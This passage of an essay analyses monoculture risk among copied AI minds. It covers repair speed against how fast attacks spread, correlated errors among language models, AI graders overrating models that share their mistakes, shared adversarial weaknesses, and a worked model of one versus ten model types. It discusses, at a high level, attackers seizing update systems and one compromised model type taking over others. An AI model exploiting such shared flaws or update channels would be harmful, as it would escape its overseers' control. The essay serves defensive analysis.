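The greatest difference between copied minds and biological clones, such as those of snails, is that a developer who discovers a weakness in a copied mind can correct the original and replace every copy. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that a fully formed mind of the newest edition can immediately replace a deleted one.

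Whether a repair arrives in time depends on how fast the attack spreads. Suppose a developer needs ten days to correct a weakness shared by a million copies. If attackers compromise 1,000 copies a day, they reach 1 percent of the population before the repair. If they strike every copy within an hour, the repair comes too late to protect any. Attackers who expect a quick repair therefore have a reason to prepare in secret and attack everywhere at once. Fast repair should prevent many slow epidemics, but it protects much less against the rare, very large events that Bostrom and Shulman describe.

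Someone must also notice the attack, and the people running the copies must install the correction. The update system is itself a danger, because anyone who seizes it can change every copy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind approve or veto later changes to it. An earlier state might recognize a malicious change, but it would still have any weakness the mind had from the beginning.

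After the repair, all the copies are identical again, so the next weakness will also affect all of them. In biological terms, the developer has replaced one clone with another. An update makes new copies differ from old ones but, unlike sex, not from each other. That may be enough protection if developers can keep changing the mind faster than attackers can find its weaknesses.

Developers can also concentrate their defence on one mind instead of dividing it among ten. However, other AI systems may do much of the checking, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that similar models tend to miss the same flaws when they write, defend and test software.

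*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a related bias when one language model's answers are used to grade other models on exam questions. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The bias was greater for models from the same company as the grader. A society that relies on one type of mind may therefore still need other types to check its answers.

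### Different models with the same weaknesses

Using minds from several companies protects against a joint failure only if their weaknesses differ. Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 language models and found that they often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

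Forecasts seem to agree even more closely, but forecasters share part of their error because they are predicting the same events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about events and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had never shared any information.

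Exam questions raise a similar problem, because some are hard for everyone. When Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) accounted for each question's difficulty in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, much of the excess agreement between models disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. But they also found almost no excess agreement when they applied the same method only to OpenAI's models, which probably have a lot in common. With so little variety to compare, the method classed any question that all these models got wrong as hard. The excess agreement reappeared when they added other companies' models. They could not determine whether the full set of models was truly independent or too uniform for the method to detect the similarity.

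When several models fail together, the harm to someone who depends on them is the same whether the cause is shared training or a hard task. The cause still matters when choosing a remedy, because training the models on different data might reduce failures from shared training but would do little about failures from hard tasks.

Mistakes on exams are also only indirect evidence about attacks. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measured shared weaknesses more directly, by estimating the smallest number of distinct attacks needed to compromise a given fraction of a group of models. In the first experiments, on small models that recognize handwritten digits, a group with varied designs and training required more attacks than a group whose members differed only in their random starting values.

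The researchers then trained 20 of the varied models on labels from a single teacher model. Fewer distinct attacks were then needed to compromise 85 percent of the group, although each model was individually about as hard to attack as before. Language models trained on a common teacher's outputs also appeared easier to compromise as a group than the models they were derived from. A company that tests only its own model would miss this change.

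To an attacker, ten companies' models may therefore amount to fewer than ten types. Greater variety might not require less accurate models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. But Kim and colleagues' results suggest that improving each model's accuracy does not by itself produce very different models.

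### One type or ten

Suppose attackers have a 10 percent chance each year of compromising any given type of mind, and that doing so gives them control of all its copies. As with software platforms, dividing the population among types with independent weaknesses doesn't change the average loss, which is a tenth of the copies per year. With ten equally common types, the chance of losing every type in the same year is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, compared with 10 percent if there is only one type. But the chance of losing at least one type rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 percent, which matters most if one compromised type could take over the others.

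The average loss changes if attackers concentrate on common types. Let the yearly risk to a type be 10 percent multiplied by its share of the population. A type with share *s* then has a 0.1*s* chance of being lost, and its loss removes a fraction *s* of all copies. The expected loss is

0.1 × (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²).

With ten equally common types, each has a 1 percent risk, and the expected loss falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. The types must be fairly equal in number for the loss to fall this much. If one type has 91 percent of the copies and nine others have 1 percent each, the expected loss is still 8.3 percent.

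Dividing the population into different types may also divide the defenders among them. If a type with a tenth of the copies attracts a tenth of the attackers but has only a tenth of the defence, its risk could return to 10 percent. Variety would then still protect against losing every copy at once, but it would not reduce the average loss.

Shared flaws weaken even that protection. Suppose each type's total risk is again 10 percent, but this includes a 5 percent chance that attackers find a flaw common to all ten. The chance of losing everything is then at least 5 percent, however many types there are.

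| Population | Chance of losing at least one type | Chance of losing every type | Expected share of copies lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One type | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Ten types, independent flaws | 65% | 1 in 10 billion | 10% |
| Ten types, risk proportional to share | 9.6% | Almost zero | 1% |
| Ten types, 5% chance of a flaw common to all | 45% | 5% | 10% |

### Variety without sex

The Red Queen argument applies best where exact copies share weaknesses and attackers favor common targets. It applies less well to differences between types, because a single attack can work on many separately built models, like a parasite that can infect every host genotype. The parallel is also weaker because developers can replace every copy of a model with an improved version, whereas a biological clone cannot replace all its living members.

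Attacks on a common mind may not make it rarer, as with operating systems, so we have little reason to expect Red Queen cycles. Owners could repair the mind and keep using it, and an attacker who captures a useful mind might even make more copies of it.

Variety might not arise without planning, even if it would make society safer. If every type has a 10 percent risk, switching from the common mind to a rare one makes a customer no safer, although it helps protect everyone else from a total collapse. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan in which many decision-makers similarly adopt the algorithm that is best for each of them and end up worse off together. If risk rises with share, however, customers have a selfish reason to choose rare types. In the example, moving from a type with nearly all the copies to one with 1 percent of them would cut a customer's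 yearly risk from almost 10 percent to 0.1 percent.

Variety among copied minds does not require sex. Developers can build ten different minds and copy each exactly, producing a population of ten clones. In biology, a sufficiently varied set of clones removes the advantage of sex, and such a set would be enough for a society that only wants protection from attackers. Mixing two minds to produce a third would be worthwhile only if it created new, resistant types more easily than building or modifying minds separately. Hanson's doubts about merging even the copies of a single emulation suggest that this could be difficult.
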